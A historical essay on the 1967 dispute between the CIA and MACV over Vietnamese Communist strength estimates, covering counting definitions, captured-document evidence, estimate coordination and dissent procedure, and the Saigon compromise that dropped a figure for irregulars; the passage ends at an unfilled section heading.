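# The 1967 dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam, and whether AI analysts could also bargain dissent away

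## Counting an enemy and agreeing an estimate

In 1967 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the American military headquarters in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), disagreed about how many enemies the United States was fighting in South Vietnam. MACV, under General William Westmoreland, put the total at 298,000. That August, CIA drafters working on a national estimate in Washington put it at 431,000 to 491,000. The final text, Special National Intelligence Estimate 14.3-67 of 13 November 1967 ("the estimate" from here on), was close to MACV's position and included no formal CIA dissent. The historian Edwin Moïse traces the public dispute from a *New York Times* article of March 1968, through a 1975 magazine article by the former CIA analyst Samuel Adams, to a 1982 CBS television documentary and Westmoreland's libel suit over it, which went to trial in late 1984.

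### What went into the count

Some of the gap came from two ways of counting. An order of battle is an official accounting of an enemy's units and strength, and MACV issued one every month for the Communist forces. Paul V. Walsh (1975), in a memorandum for the CIA's Deputy Legislative Counsel, wrote that analysts add a unit to such a list only after it has met rigid tests, such as the capture of prisoners or of a certain number of official documents from its headquarters. The total is therefore bound to run low and lag behind events. Estimators apply looser tests and try to quantify what the list is known to miss by reasoned judgement, so their totals are usually higher. In June 1966, CIA analysts suggested that less conservative criteria might add a third to MACV's figures.

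Walsh was defending the agency against Adams's charges, and the distinction was less clear in practice than he made it sound. It fits regular battalions, which leave behind prisoners and documents, but MACV had no strict count of the village forces to defend. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a study by the former CIA estimator Harold Ford, quotes the veteran analyst George Allen as saying that the command had done almost no real research on these forces and was still using a "guesstimate" that Allen's own team had made early in 1962.

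The two sides also disagreed about whom to count. In Walsh's account, MACV counted combat troops, their support forces and armed guerrillas. CIA analysts accepted that as a fair definition of the combat threat, but thought the United States had to cope with the whole insurgency, so the total should also include the armed militia and the political organisation.

The regular forces were the least trouble to estimate. In its November estimate, the CIA (1967) put them at about 118,000 and called its information on them good, but its information on everyone else was much less reliable, less current and less detailed. The CIA table for 1 October lists 54,000 soldiers of the North Vietnamese Army and 64,000 in the main and local forces of the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents of the South. According to a companion paper from August, CIA's *Problems of Viet Cong Recruitment and Morale* (1967),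 main force units came directly under the Communists' Central Office for South Vietnam or its regions, and local force units came under the party committees of provinces and districts. Both forces had once been almost entirely Southern, but by 1967 many of the replacements came from the North.

The administrative services supported the regulars and included headquarters staffs, medics, and ordnance and supply units, from the central command down to the districts. Their size varied widely from province to province. It is hard to say where the category ends because, as the CIA estimators noted, almost anyone under Viet Cong control could be pressed into such work for a time.

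Guerrillas were mostly full-time fighters in squads and platoons who could operate away from their home villages. They carried out sabotage and terrorism, protected villages, collected taxes and helped the larger units. The three groups below them are the irregulars, though some papers of 1966 and 1967 put guerrillas under that word too. The CIA estimate describes them as follows:

- The self-defense forces were part-time militia who stayed in their home areas. They included people of all ages and many women, and were largely unarmed and only partly trained. They built bunkers, gave warning of approaching troops and defended their hamlets, and in doing so they inflicted casualties.
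- The secret self-defense forces lived in areas that the South Vietnamese government held or contested, and worked mainly as clandestine informants.
- The Assault Youth served full time in companies and platoons, mostly moving supplies, often on or near the battlefield. Some had arms. Many went on to the main and local forces.

The last category was the political cadre, the officials of the National Liberation Front and the Communist party in the South, down to the hamlet level. They governed Viet Cong territory and raised manpower and supplies there. Because their work was not primarily military, the CIA estimators left them out of the military order of battle, but called them a key element that the allies would have to overcome.

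A reasonable analyst could argue either way about the militia. An unarmed grandmother digging a bunker is far less dangerous than a North Vietnamese rifleman, and a total that counts them together is of little use to a commander. But the bunker still contributed to American deaths, and the hamlet that dug it also supplied recruits. The political scientist James Wirtz concluded in 1991 that organisational definitions of this kind drove the whole dispute. Moïse calls that a misunderstanding, and points to military intelligence officers who later testified that superiors had pressed them into compiling figures they did not believe. Definitions explain how two honest offices could start with very different estimates, but not why an officer would sign his name to a number he thought was false.

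### Attrition and the crossover point

Totals mattered so much because MACV was measuring progress by attrition. Enemy strength at the end of a month equals strength at the start, plus recruits from the South and infiltrators from the North, minus losses. The force starts to shrink at the "crossover point", when losses exceed recruitment and infiltration combined. Ford reports that MACV's staff, which had been claiming heavy enemy losses for some time, predicted in mid-1967 that the crossover would soon come. The CIA used similar reasoning in November, when it concluded that the Communists would need intensive recruiting and far more infiltration than in 1967 to keep regulars and guerrillas near their current strength.

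A larger starting figure upsets this calculation, partly because the same losses make up a smaller share of the force. Hypothetical losses of 100,000 a year would destroy a third of a force of 300,000 but only a fifth of a force of 500,000. Leaving the militia out of the count also left out some of the enemy's potential replacements. According to the CIA's August paper, the Viet Cong main force had drawn heavily on guerrillas and self-defense forces to fill its ranks since mid-1965.

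The CIA estimators excluded the irregulars from the military total, reasoning that they were not offensive forces, yet acknowledged that some of them accounted for part of the Communists' military losses. Counting militiamen as losses without including them in enemy strength makes the enemy appear to be wearing out faster than he is. The size of this effect depends on how many of the dead were militia, which nobody knew with any precision.

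A revision could also have looked like enemy growth. The CIA explained in the estimate that the new figures for the non-regular forces reflected better information and analysis, not an increase in actual strength. But a monthly series that MACV had been using to show decline would suddenly have jumped, just as its officers were forecasting the crossover.

### From request to issue

A national estimate was meant to settle such disputes, or at least to describe them to the President and his advisers. The Director of Central Intelligence, who in 1967 was Richard Helms, was responsible for it. He ran the CIA and presided over the whole intelligence community. His Office of National Estimates, a small CIA group, drafted the estimate. His Special Assistant for Vietnam Affairs, George Carver, coordinated the agency's work on the war, and Adams was one of the CIA analysts who supplied the research.

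MACV was a field command and had no seat on the United States Intelligence Board, the committee of agency heads that ruled on every estimate. But its officers joined the drafting sessions, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had a seat, defended MACV's figures there. The State Department took part through its Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The National Security Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Bureau of Investigation also had seats, though the last two usually had little to add on subjects like Viet Cong manpower.

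Sherman Kent, who headed the Office of National Estimates until the end of 1967, began writing a history of the procedure for producing estimates in 1965. Much of the procedure rested on custom. A request came in, often from the White House staff or the State or Defense Department, and the board authorised the work. The office then circulated terms of reference, which listed the questions the estimate should answer and described the evidence each agency should send. The agencies replied in writing or, increasingly by the 1960s, in an afternoon's discussion.

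The office's staff wrote a draft from this material, and the Board of National Estimates reviewed it. This board was a panel of about a dozen senior officers within the office who had no administrative duties, and it was separate from the Intelligence Board. CIA specialists from other offices often attended the review, which gave them a chance to change the text before outsiders saw it.

The next stage was coordination, in which agencies negotiate the wording and figures of a joint estimate before it is issued. Their representatives went through the draft paragraph by paragraph with the Board of National Estimates. The best of them brought typed replacements for the sentences they disliked. The chairman would give way on small points to save the agency heads time, but on important ones convention required him to hold firm, isolate the disagreement and press the objector to state it as a dissent.

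After coordination, the office briefed the Director on any unresolved disagreements. The Director then chaired a meeting of the Intelligence Board, whose members concurred or dissented. The cover of an estimate usually carried the words "Submitted by" the Director and "Concurred in by" the board, as on CIA's 1968 estimate *Southeast Asia After Vietnam*. An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, but drafts of SNIE 14.3-67 were already in dispute by late June 1967, and the paper did not appear until mid-November.

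### Who could write a footnote

The agencies could not outvote the Director, even when they all disagreed with him, and he could not make them agree. Dissent footnotes, in which a named agency recorded its disagreement with a passage, made this arrangement workable. Without them, the drafters would have had to bargain every difference down to something bland or force a text on colleagues who rejected it, so Kent regarded the right to dissent as indispensable. It was the system's main protection against false consensus, an agreed text that shows less disagreement than there was among its authors.

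*On the Accuracy*, a 1969 article by Kent's successor, Abbot Smith, counted some 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950 and noted that many carried one or more dissents. A dissenter could write almost anything at almost any length, though custom discouraged him from reminding readers that he had been right before or attacking his colleagues' good faith. It was harder to get a dissent printed prominently. In one case a dissenter wanted a long footnote printed in full beside the opening conclusions, where a busy reader would see it, but the chairman allowed only a short version there, with a reference to the rest.

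Officers used the device on the Vietnam estimate itself. In the 21 October draft of CIA's *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for fighting in South Vietnam* (1967), the representative of the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from a sentence saying that Communist supply systems had expanded since 1965 and had met the demands of heavier combat. American aircraft had been bombing the North for more than two years, so the Air Force had an obvious interest in that sentence. Still, the dissent shows that an objector with standing could get his disagreement recorded, even over a single sentence.

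A CIA analyst who disagreed with an estimate lacked the standing to dissent formally. According to a CIA summary, the governing directive required members of the Intelligence Board to concur "or, if not in concurrence, to provide written dissent". The intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force had lost their seats by 1964 but kept the same right. A representative at the drafting table could enter a reservation, which became a formal footnote only if his chief adopted it. Analysts had no right to dissent in any agency, but one at State or Defense could try to persuade a chief who was free to disagree with the Director's text. A CIA analyst did not have this option because his chief was the Director.

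The CIA could formally dissent from its own Director, because since 1961 the Deputy Director had held a separate seat on the Intelligence Board as the CIA's representative. Kent thought the idea absurd, and no deputy tried it until 1974. On the concurrence page of the CIA's August paper, Edward Proctor signed for the Deputy Director alongside the heads of the State, Defense and National Security Agency intelligence organisations. The Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI abstained because the subject was outside their jurisdiction.

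The Director also had no ordinary way to dissent. In 1956 Allen Dulles disagreed with his whole committee about the likely Arab reaction to American arms for Israel. He gave the majority view one paragraph of the main text and his own view the next, each labeled, though he could have forced the majority into a footnote. When the Vietnam numbers came before Helms in 1967, he had this precedent for printing two figures side by side.

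An analyst who lost the argument inside the CIA could put his objections on file. One analyst, in all likelihood Adams, did so on 9 November 1967 in CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), calling them "my views and not necessarily those of my office". Readers of the estimate would never see such a memorandum. The higher count could have appeared there as a dissent only if the State Department or another agency entitled to dissent had taken it up. Helms could have issued the higher figure himself and left the Defense Intelligence Agency to dissent in a footnote. Ford records that when Adams complained about the final text, Abbot Smith told him that Helms had accepted the military's figure and that "it was his paper ultimately".

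## 1966 to mid-1967: captured documents against the official count

In 1962 Allen's team guessed the number of irregulars, and for more than four years nobody did the research to replace that guess. MACV's figures from 1966 and early 1967 counted guerrillas as irregulars but left out the Assault Youth entirely.

Even the size of the original guess is unclear. Adams put it at 100,000 in the CIA memorandum he filed on 9 November 1967, but at 125,000 in CIA's *History of Strength Estimates of Viet Cong Irregulars* (1968), which he wrote the following March. According to the later memorandum, MACV cut the figure twice in 1963, down to between 60,000 and 80,000. It cited heavy Viet Cong casualties and the strategic hamlet program, which was supposed to keep villagers out of reach of Viet Cong recruiters. Adams believed MACV also made the cuts so that the overall total could keep falling while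 it added men to its count of the main and local forces, but he gave no evidence for this.

After President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam fell in November 1963, MACV raised its estimate back to between 100,000 and 120,000. It then adopted the South Vietnamese army's numbers, and early in 1965 its order of battle listed 103,573 irregulars: 34,315 guerrillas, 35,661 militiamen and 33,597 members of the secret self-defense forces. That total stood until May 1966, when the South Vietnamese supplied a new one, 112,760, with no breakdown. Although it was precise enough to look like the result of a count, the official figure was still about the same as in 1962, when the Americans in the country were advisers and the war was far smaller.

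MACV's counts of two other categories had similar problems. In *The Vietnam Situation: An Analysis and Estimate*, dated 23 May 1967, the CIA (1967) noted that MACV's figure of 39,000 political cadre dated from early 1965 and left out the hamlets, where most cadre would normally serve. MACV's figure of 25,000 administrative service troops included fewer than a dozen provincial staffs and no district staffs, although the Viet Cong had divided the South into 36 provinces and more than 200 districts.

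### Losses that did not fit

Adams joined the CIA in 1963 and spent his first years working on the Congo. In August 1965 he moved to Vietnam, with an assignment to study enemy morale. He later told the story in a *Harper's* article, which Stearman (1975), in *U.S. Participation in the "Fishhook" Operation*, circulated to colleagues on the White House staff. Adams wrote the article from memory, and he admitted in an oral history interview that it had minor errors in its dates (Adams, 1984).

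When Adams visited Saigon early in 1966, the CIA station chief told him that no statistics in Vietnam were worth anything and that he should read captured documents. The documents included unit rosters, one of which listed 77 men, with 60 present for duty. Of the 17 missing, two had malaria, two were at training school and 13 had deserted. Adams collected enough rosters to work out a desertion rate and applied it to the whole enemy army. However he did the calculation, he got at least 50,000 deserters a year, and once he got 100,000.

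The allies were also killing, wounding or capturing almost 150,000 of the enemy a year, so annual losses came to between 200,000 and 250,000. Adams gave the official strength then as 270,000 in the *Harper's* article and as 280,000 in a television interview for CBS's *The Uncounted Enemy* (1982). He thought an army of either size could hardly last more than another year or two with such losses. His superiors were delighted. He briefed the Director, Admiral William Raborn, and the head of research called him the outstanding analyst in the directorate.

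Replacements would have slowed the collapse but not prevented it. In May 1967 the CIA estimated combined recruitment and infiltration at no more than about 14,000 a month, or 168,000 a year. At the rate of losses Adams estimated, the force would still have shrunk by 32,000 to 82,000 men in a year. But MACV's own count of the main and local forces rose from 85,000 in January 1966 to over 115,000 in May 1967.

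Something in Adams's calculation was wrong, but he could not tell what from the calculation alone. He considered that many wounded men return to duty, that commanders may exaggerate the casualties they inflict, and that a few dozen rosters are a thin basis for a national desertion rate. A CIA team that included four psychiatrists had gone to Saigon to check his findings and had come back convinced that Viet Cong morale was generally good. Adams went over his premises again and decided to trust the captured documents on casualties and desertions. The remaining possibility was an error in the estimate of the army's size, which Allen had already told him was suspect.

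### From two provinces to the whole country

On 19 August 1966 Adams received a translation of a report from the Viet Cong headquarters in Binh Dinh province. It listed just over 50,000 guerrillas and militiamen in the province, while the official order of battle listed 4,500. Adams then searched his file of some 600 document bulletins for other discrepancies and almost immediately found one for Phu Yen province, where the Viet Cong reported 11,000 and the official count was 1,400. Within three days he had written a memorandum suggesting that the total for all enemy forces might be 200,000 too low.

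The Viet Cong reports for the two provinces listed a total of 61,000 men, where the official count had 5,900. Correcting only those two entries would have added about 55,000 to the national figure of 112,760, an increase of nearly half from two of the country's 44 provinces. Extending the correction to the other 42 is much riskier. Multiplying the national figure by the same ratio, about 10.3, gives nearly 1.2 million irregulars, roughly four times the highest figure that Adams proposed for them in 1966.

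The result is absurd because the two provinces were not a fair sample. Binh Dinh had caught Adams's attention because its gap was so large, and he found Phu Yen by looking for more gaps like it. Provinces where the official figure was nearly right would not have stood out.

Population offers a better basis for extrapolation. An analyst works out how many irregulars the Viet Cong raised per head in places they controlled, then applies that rate to everyone under their control. An informal CIA study of January 1967 combined captured documents with population statistics and arrived at 304,000 irregulars for August 1966. Figures that Adams cited later give an idea of how such a calculation runs:

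- A document from the Viet Cong's high command, apparently of April 1966, gave 330,000 irregulars: 180,000 guerrillas and 150,000 militiamen.
- Another document suggested that the Viet Cong believed they controlled 5 million people early that year. 330,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 6.6 percent.
- A third suggested that they lost 440,000 of those people over the next two quarters, which left 4.56 million.
- 4,560,000 × 6.6 percent = about 301,000 irregulars by the autumn.

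This is very close to the 304,000 in the January study, which the CIA finished before the document with the 330,000 figure became available. The agreement is some evidence that the estimates are about right, though both calculations depended on Viet Cong documents.

The population figure is the easiest part of the estimate to challenge. The Saigon government thought the Viet Cong controlled only 3,358,000 people in December 1965, and 6.6 percent of that is 222,000. Arguably, the rate and the population have to use the same definition of control, but then the estimate depends on whether the Viet Cong's own definition was realistic. A single national rate also hides regional differences, and a return from early 1966 is little evidence about a village that had since lost half its people.

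CIA analysts conceded that many of the captured provincial records were obviously estimates and not tabulations of actual squads and platoons. Adams thought Viet Cong personnel records were essentially honest, but he allowed in his November 1967 memorandum that some officials probably inflated their numbers to look good, and that others may have understated them so that higher headquarters would not take their men. He had no way of measuring either tendency. But the official figure was so low that his case would hold even if the records were greatly inflated. Half of the Viet Cong's 330,000 would be 165,000, nearly 50 percent more than the official 112,760.

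### Who else thought the count was low

By Adams's account, his August memorandum came back a few days later with a routing slip and no comments. He wrote a second one and eventually found it in a safe, in a folder marked "Indefinite Hold". The CIA issued a third version on 8 September 1966, "after considerable hesitation" in Adams's words, as a draft working paper that suggested at least doubling the figure for irregulars. It went to MACV soon afterwards, and in October MACV asked its people in the provinces for new estimates. By the end of the year Adams had completed a longer study, with 83 footnotes, which put the irregulars at 250,000 to 300,000. The CIA never published it. The stated reason was that MACV was about to publish its own study, which had still not appeared in November 1967.

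Ford found that many CIA officers shared Adams's general conclusion until at least the middle of 1967, and that several of them passed it on to senior officials. Adams understandably felt alone, though. In the *Harper's* article he described himself as the only analyst in Washington working full time on the Viet Cong, which may well have been true, and wrote that the superiors around him did not want to know. CBS also introduced him to viewers as a lone analyst.

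In September 1966 Carver told a military aide at the White House that MACV's figure for irregulars might be "extremely low". In January 1967 he advised the CIA's Deputy Director for Intelligence that the overall total "should be raised, perhaps doubled". That same month the Office of National Estimates told Helms that captured documents strongly suggested there had been about 200,000 irregulars at the beginning of 1965, and that the number had probably since grown to between 250,000 and 300,000. In April Carver took Adams's conclusions to Robert Komer, a White House adviser who was about to become Westmoreland's deputy for pacification, and said the total might be as high as 500,000. Allen, by then Carver's deputy, was Adams's strongest supporter. He had studied the war in Indochina since the early 1950s and knew that Hanoi's commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, believed guerrillas and militia had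 a strategic role of their own.

CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), Walsh's reply to Adams's charges, lists further warnings. A report for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in August 1966 said that the figure for irregulars might need "drastic upward revision". A November memorandum to Komer, CIA's *Viet Cong Recruitment* (1966), contained a similar warning, and a December report for the Deputy Secretary of Defense used estimates drawn largely from Adams's research. CIA's *Review Who the Hell*, a review of a biography of Adams, likewise says that many civilian and military analysts had agreed with him about the numbers. According to the review, Adams stood out because he went on fighting after 1967.

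The CIA had an obvious interest in this version of events, and Ford had spent most of his career there. But several of the warnings appear in documents written before there was any scandal. Adams's complaint is stronger as a criticism of how the agency proceeded. Its officers privately told powerful people that the count was badly wrong, while the study that made the case in detail stayed a draft.

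They also doubted the precision of his estimates. By December 1966 Adams thought the enemy numbered 600,000 in all, but the Office of National Estimates did not accept a total that high. According to the CIA statement, most of his colleagues and superiors wanted much more research before they challenged MACV outright.

### Honolulu and the half-million estimate

In January 1967 General Earle Wheeler, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained about conflicting figures for enemy strength and infiltration. The Pacific command then brought together analysts from its own headquarters, MACV, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. They met in Honolulu from 6 to 12 February with instructions to agree on definitions, methods and reporting procedures.

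By then MACV had received the replies from the provinces. Its delegates disclosed that the replies indicated 198,000 irregulars, including about 65,000 guerrillas, and that another MACV study put the political cadre at about 90,000. The CIA delegates handed over Adams's draft, with its figure of 250,000 to 300,000 irregulars. The two estimates of irregulars still differed by at least 50,000, but both were far above the official 112,760. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, promised to revise the figures upward, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*, a short biography of Adams.

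The official figure did not change. CIA's April 1967 memorandum *Order of Battle Concept for Vietnam* reported that the conference had made some procedural changes but had generally endorsed MACV's approach. It described the military order of battle as MACV's responsibility and the agency's role as mostly advice and coordination, but it also criticized MACV's methods. According to the memorandum, MACV would not list a type of unit even as "possible" unless a document or prisoner specifically mentioned one, even when it had confirmed that the enemy was creating such units throughout his army. MACV also assumed that the Viet Cong could draw on only 10 percent of the manpower in secured areas and 30 percent in areas that the allies were clearing, although clandestine cells recruited in both. And it gave too little weight to women, although recent Viet Cong directives called for them to make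 up as much as a third of recruits to the guerrillas and the Assault Youth.

The same officers advised MACV to stop counting political cadre together with soldiers, because the total mixed "apples and peanuts". This was a concession to the command's way of thinking. But the officers still classed the militia as military forces, along with the guerrillas, because the enemy organised his forces that way.

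In April McNamara asked the CIA for regular assessments of its own, covering enemy strength, the bombing of the North and the progress of pacification. He had doubted the command's reports since at least 1964, when he told Allen that the situation was far worse than the Pentagon as a whole realised. Ford calls the request extraordinary, since the CIA was a civilian agency and had done no organised work on the order of battle until then. It would also report its figures to the Secretary of Defense without first clearing them with MACV or the Defense Intelligence Agency. By May, Helms could see how disruptive this might become.

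The CIA's paper of 23 May put the whole disagreement into numbers. MACV's figures are those of its official order of battle.

| Category | MACV, May 1967 | CIA, 23 May 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces | 115,000 | 115,000, probably somewhat low |
| Administrative services | 25,000 | 75,000–100,000 |
| Irregulars, including guerrillas | 113,000 | about 200,000 |
| Political cadre | 39,000 | about 80,000 |
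| Total | 292,000 | about 500,000, perhaps more |

The CIA's four categories add up to between 470,000 and 495,000. Adding the Assault Youth, whom analysts very roughly estimated in the low tens of thousands, would bring the total to about half a million. The total may count some people twice, because the analysts did not know how many village officials also served in the militia.

Irregulars account for less than half of the gap between the two columns, about 87,000 out of roughly 180,000 to 200,000. The rest comes from service troops and political cadre. Agreeing on whether irregulars were soldiers would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides also differed widely in their counts of people who worked full time for the Viet Cong.

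The higher total also mattered for attrition. The analysts wrote that if the Communists had an organised base of close to half a million to draw on, it was hard to see how they could soon run short of replacements for their combat units. They thought monthly losses might be approaching the intake of 14,000 men but probably did not exceed it.

### Westmoreland's objection

MACV's intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, had also come to accept a higher count. In early 1967 American troops overran a Viet Cong stronghold and captured hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, which his staff compared with the reports from the provinces. According to Moïse, the result was a joint study by MACV and the South Vietnamese general staff, dated 18 May, that greatly increased the estimates for guerrillas, self-defense forces and secret self-defense forces. McChristian sent it to Komer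 three days later, and Komer asked the CIA to evaluate it.

Hawkins and McChristian gave Westmoreland the new figures that spring, after he had returned from a trip to Washington. According to CBS, he had told the President on that trip that enemy strength had levelled off at 285,000 and that the crossover point had come. CBS put the increase in the briefing at about 200,000. The studies MACV had disclosed at Honolulu suggest a smaller increase, of about 85,000 irregulars and 51,000 cadre, but even that would have raised the official total from 292,000 to around 428,000.

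All three men described the meeting on camera in the early 1980s. Hawkins, who later testified about the pressure on his figures, recalled that Westmoreland asked what he was going to tell the press, Congress and the President. McChristian had the impression that Westmoreland feared a "political bombshell" if the numbers went to Washington. Westmoreland agreed that he had rejected the estimate. He told the interviewer he had thought it specious because, at hamlet level, it counted teenagers and old men without "any military capability of consequence". He acknowledged that he also had a political reason, that officials and reporters in Washington would not understand the change, but he denied that this was the fundamental one.

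The interviewees were recalling events from about fifteen years earlier, and the programme's editing became the subject of a lawsuit. But Westmoreland was speaking against his own interest when he admitted to any political motive, and Moïse judges that the witnesses CBS gave the most time described events accurately. The programme is less reliable on who knew about the higher figure for irregulars. Its narrator said that Westmoreland had withheld the evidence from the President and the Joint Chiefs. Westmoreland did keep the figure out of the official count, but it had reached Washington by 23 May, when a CIA paper gave 198,000 as MACV's own tentative estimate.

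There were reasonable arguments for caution. Most of the militia were part-time and many were unarmed, the evidence on them was poor, and the Viet Cong may have inflated their own figures. Even the CIA analysts worried that readers would mistake a better count for growth in enemy forces.

Adams disputed Westmoreland's view that the self-defense militia was militarily insignificant. In his 1984 interview, he said that mines and booby traps caused about 3 percent of American casualties in the Second World War but about a third in Vietnam, where the militia probably planted most of them.

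The other objections were reasons to print a wide range, or to list the militia on a separate line with a description of what they did, but not to keep 113,000, which had less evidence behind it than any of the proposed replacements. MACV's figures for irregulars came mainly from what allied provincial officials thought likely, given the population and the degree of Viet Cong control, and its staff had extrapolated to get a new figure for the political cadre. But Westmoreland told CBS that his command had dealt with every village and hamlet separately and had not extrapolated.

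McChristian left Vietnam around the beginning of June, and Brigadier General Phillip Davidson replaced him. McChristian suspected that people had disliked his reporting, but he had held the post since 1965, so a transfer was not unusual and its timing proves little about the motive. The change in MACV's position is easier to establish. Adams recalled that until then the two staffs had argued over how many people belonged in each category, but not seriously over which categories to count. According to Adams, the CIA's Saigon station cabled headquarters on the day McChristian left that MACV intelligence now wanted to drop the self-defense and secret self-defense forces.

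Adams put the two groups at about 120,000 people and said hardly anyone disputed the number at the time. By the breakdown MACV had shown at Honolulu, removing the two groups from the 198,000 irregulars would leave only about 65,000 guerrillas, well below the 113,000 the command had been listing all along.

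## Summer 1967: the deadlock in drafting and the agreement in Saigon

MACV proposed to drop the militia while Washington was still drafting the national estimate, which needed a figure for the militia. Jake Blood's *Intelligence Drama Three Act Tragedy* divides the dispute of 1967 into three conferences: Honolulu in February, CIA headquarters at Langley, Virginia, in August, and Saigon in September. Like Adams, Blood dates the open fight from the change of leadership in MACV's intelligence staff. On 14 September the two sides settled on figures for every category except the irregulars, for whom they agreed to print no number.

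### Helms asks for one figure

In January 1967 Helms predicted that officials would play "the Vietnam numbers game" with "ever increasing heat and political overtones". After McNamara asked the CIA for independent figures, Helms told the agency and its military counterparts to agree on a figure if they possibly could. Their estimate had to address enemy strength, but they deadlocked over it. Late in June, Ford reports, Helms called the agencies together, described the numbers as "the most important disagreement about the war", and sent everyone back to work, saying "we've got to come to an agreement".

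An agency that objected could have written a footnote, so the procedure did not require everyone to accept the same figure. Demanding that they do so favours whichever side is less free to change its figure, because the other side can then end the deadlock only by giving way.

MACV's delegates had very little freedom. In July Hawkins, the command's order-of-battle chief, told Allen that MACV's count was "a command position" and that "we have to stay within a total figure of 300,000", though he said he personally shared Allen's estimate of 500,000. In Washington, the Defense Intelligence Agency kept defending MACV's official figures.

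Carver was still pressing for a higher count. In June he cabled Komer, now Westmoreland's deputy in Saigon, that MACV's figures suffered from a "cultural lag" and had never caught up with the growth of the enemy's non-combat forces between 1962 and 1966. Komer cabled Carver the same month that any upward revision would make it look as if the United States had been doing a poor job of reducing the enemy's strength. When Carver visited Saigon in July, Komer added that higher figures would cause MACV political problems while Westmoreland was asking for more troops.

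Komer had earlier believed that MACV was underestimating enemy strength. Ford quotes a record of a White House meeting in March at which Komer was scornful of the command's intelligence staff, particularly for this reason.

### The August sessions

MACV and the Pacific command both sent officers to the drafting sessions at Langley. The Washington draft put the enemy at 431,000 to 491,000, including 120,000 irregulars, who were counted separately from guerrillas. The drafters gave a range 40,000 wide for guerrillas but a single figure for irregulars, although the CIA knew less about irregulars than about any other group in the estimate. A critic could fairly have asked for a wide range for irregulars too. MACV wanted the irregulars figure removed, and the delegates still could not agree after what Walsh calls extended debate.

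Senior officials were already using a much lower total. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V, Vietnam 1967* includes an aide's notes of a White House meeting on the evening of 18 August. When President Lyndon Johnson asked how to answer talk of a stalemate, Wheeler replied that there was none, and Johnson said that this answer was not good enough. Later in the meeting, Secretary of State Rusk and McNamara said they should watch "the 300,000 enemy in the south" because that was where "the 100,000 casualties" were. Wheeler said that about 55,000 of the 300,000 were North Vietnamese.

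The enemy was losing a third of its force by those figures, and between 20 and 23 percent by the total in the Langley draft. McNamara had been asking for the CIA's own assessments since April, so his use of the round number is weak evidence of what he believed. But a published estimate of 431,000 or more would have contradicted the figure that he, Rusk and Wheeler were using with the President.

Komer told Carver in an August cable from Saigon, probably the one that Moïse dates to the 19th, that he saw no case for counting "low-grade part-time hamlet self-defense forces". He wrote that including them would cause a "ruckus" and widen the credibility gap just as the command was moving towards "much more valid estimates". On 20 August Westmoreland and his deputy, General Creighton Abrams, each cabled Wheeler and Admiral Sharp, the Pacific commander.

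Abrams wrote in his cable that including the self-defense and secret self-defense forces in the estimate would bring the total to 420,000 to 431,000, while the command had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote, and reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase. He wanted both groups left out of the estimate's strength figures.

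In the passage that Ford quotes, Abrams does not argue that the militia was smaller than this. MACV could have reached his upper figure of 431,000 from its own numbers. The provincial returns it had disclosed at Honolulu implied about 133,000 militiamen, excluding guerrillas, and adding these to the 298,000 that MACV later proposed in Saigon gives that total. The range in the Langley draft also started at 431,000. So MACV's and the CIA's estimates of the militia's size were close in August, and Abrams was arguing in the cable about what would happen if the public learned the number.

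Abrams's concern about the press was reasonable, and the CIA's own analysts shared it. But explaining the change would have meant telling reporters that the command's earlier figures were wrong.

### Carver in Saigon

Wheeler and Helms then agreed to send a delegation to Saigon to seek a consensus with MACV directly. Carver led the delegation, which included William Hyland of the Office of National Estimates, Adams and a second analyst from the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, two analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and one from the State Department's intelligence bureau.

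Their positions differed. George Fowler, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior civilian analyst on Vietnam, took positions about halfway between Carver's and MACV's. Bob Layton, an analyst at the CIA's Saigon station, recalled that Hyland told Adams the particular numbers made little difference, and that Adams was raging at what he called "rug bazaar bargaining".

Colonel Daniel Graham, who headed estimates for MACV's intelligence staff, led the other side. He had been predicting the crossover point for some time. MACV's officers said that the irregulars were too varied and too loosely organised to classify, that there was little hard intelligence on them, and that they mattered little to the enemy's war effort. According to Ford, Carver's team exposed major flaws in the evidence for MACV's own figures, but Graham would not change his position.

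On 10 September Carver cabled Helms that the mission had been "frustratingly unproductive since MACV stonewalling, obviously under orders". MACV's officers would not accept a total above 298,000. Carver thought it an "inescapable conclusion" that Westmoreland, with Komer's encouragement, had given instructions "tantamount to direct order" that the total must not exceed 300,000. The reason seemed to be that a higher figure would bring unacceptable press criticism. He wrote that MACV could not seriously discuss the evidence under such an order, and that the delegation was wasting its time unless he could loosen "this straitjacket".

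Carver met Komer and Davidson, MACV's new intelligence chief, the next day. The meeting ended in an impasse. Davidson repeatedly interrupted Carver and accused him of impugning his integrity. He called MACV's figures a "final offer, not subject to discussion".

Komer talked for an hour. He complained that MACV could not convince the press or the public of the "great progress" it was making, and said that nobody should say anything to detract from that image. He called the Washington draft "sloppy, thin and altogether disappointing", and said that the CIA had only a few analysts on Vietnam, none of whom knew much about it. He then said that the estimate must not put a number on the irregulars, because that "would produce a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

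Two days later, on 13 September, Carver changed course and cabled Helms that he had worked out a compromise with Westmoreland, subject to Helms's approval. He had agreed not to give a number for the irregulars, which he described as a major concession on MACV's main sticking point. MACV, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the CIA all accepted the terms on 14 September, over Adams's protests. Carver had instructions to return with an agreed figure, but he also had other reasons for giving way.

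### How firm was the ceiling?

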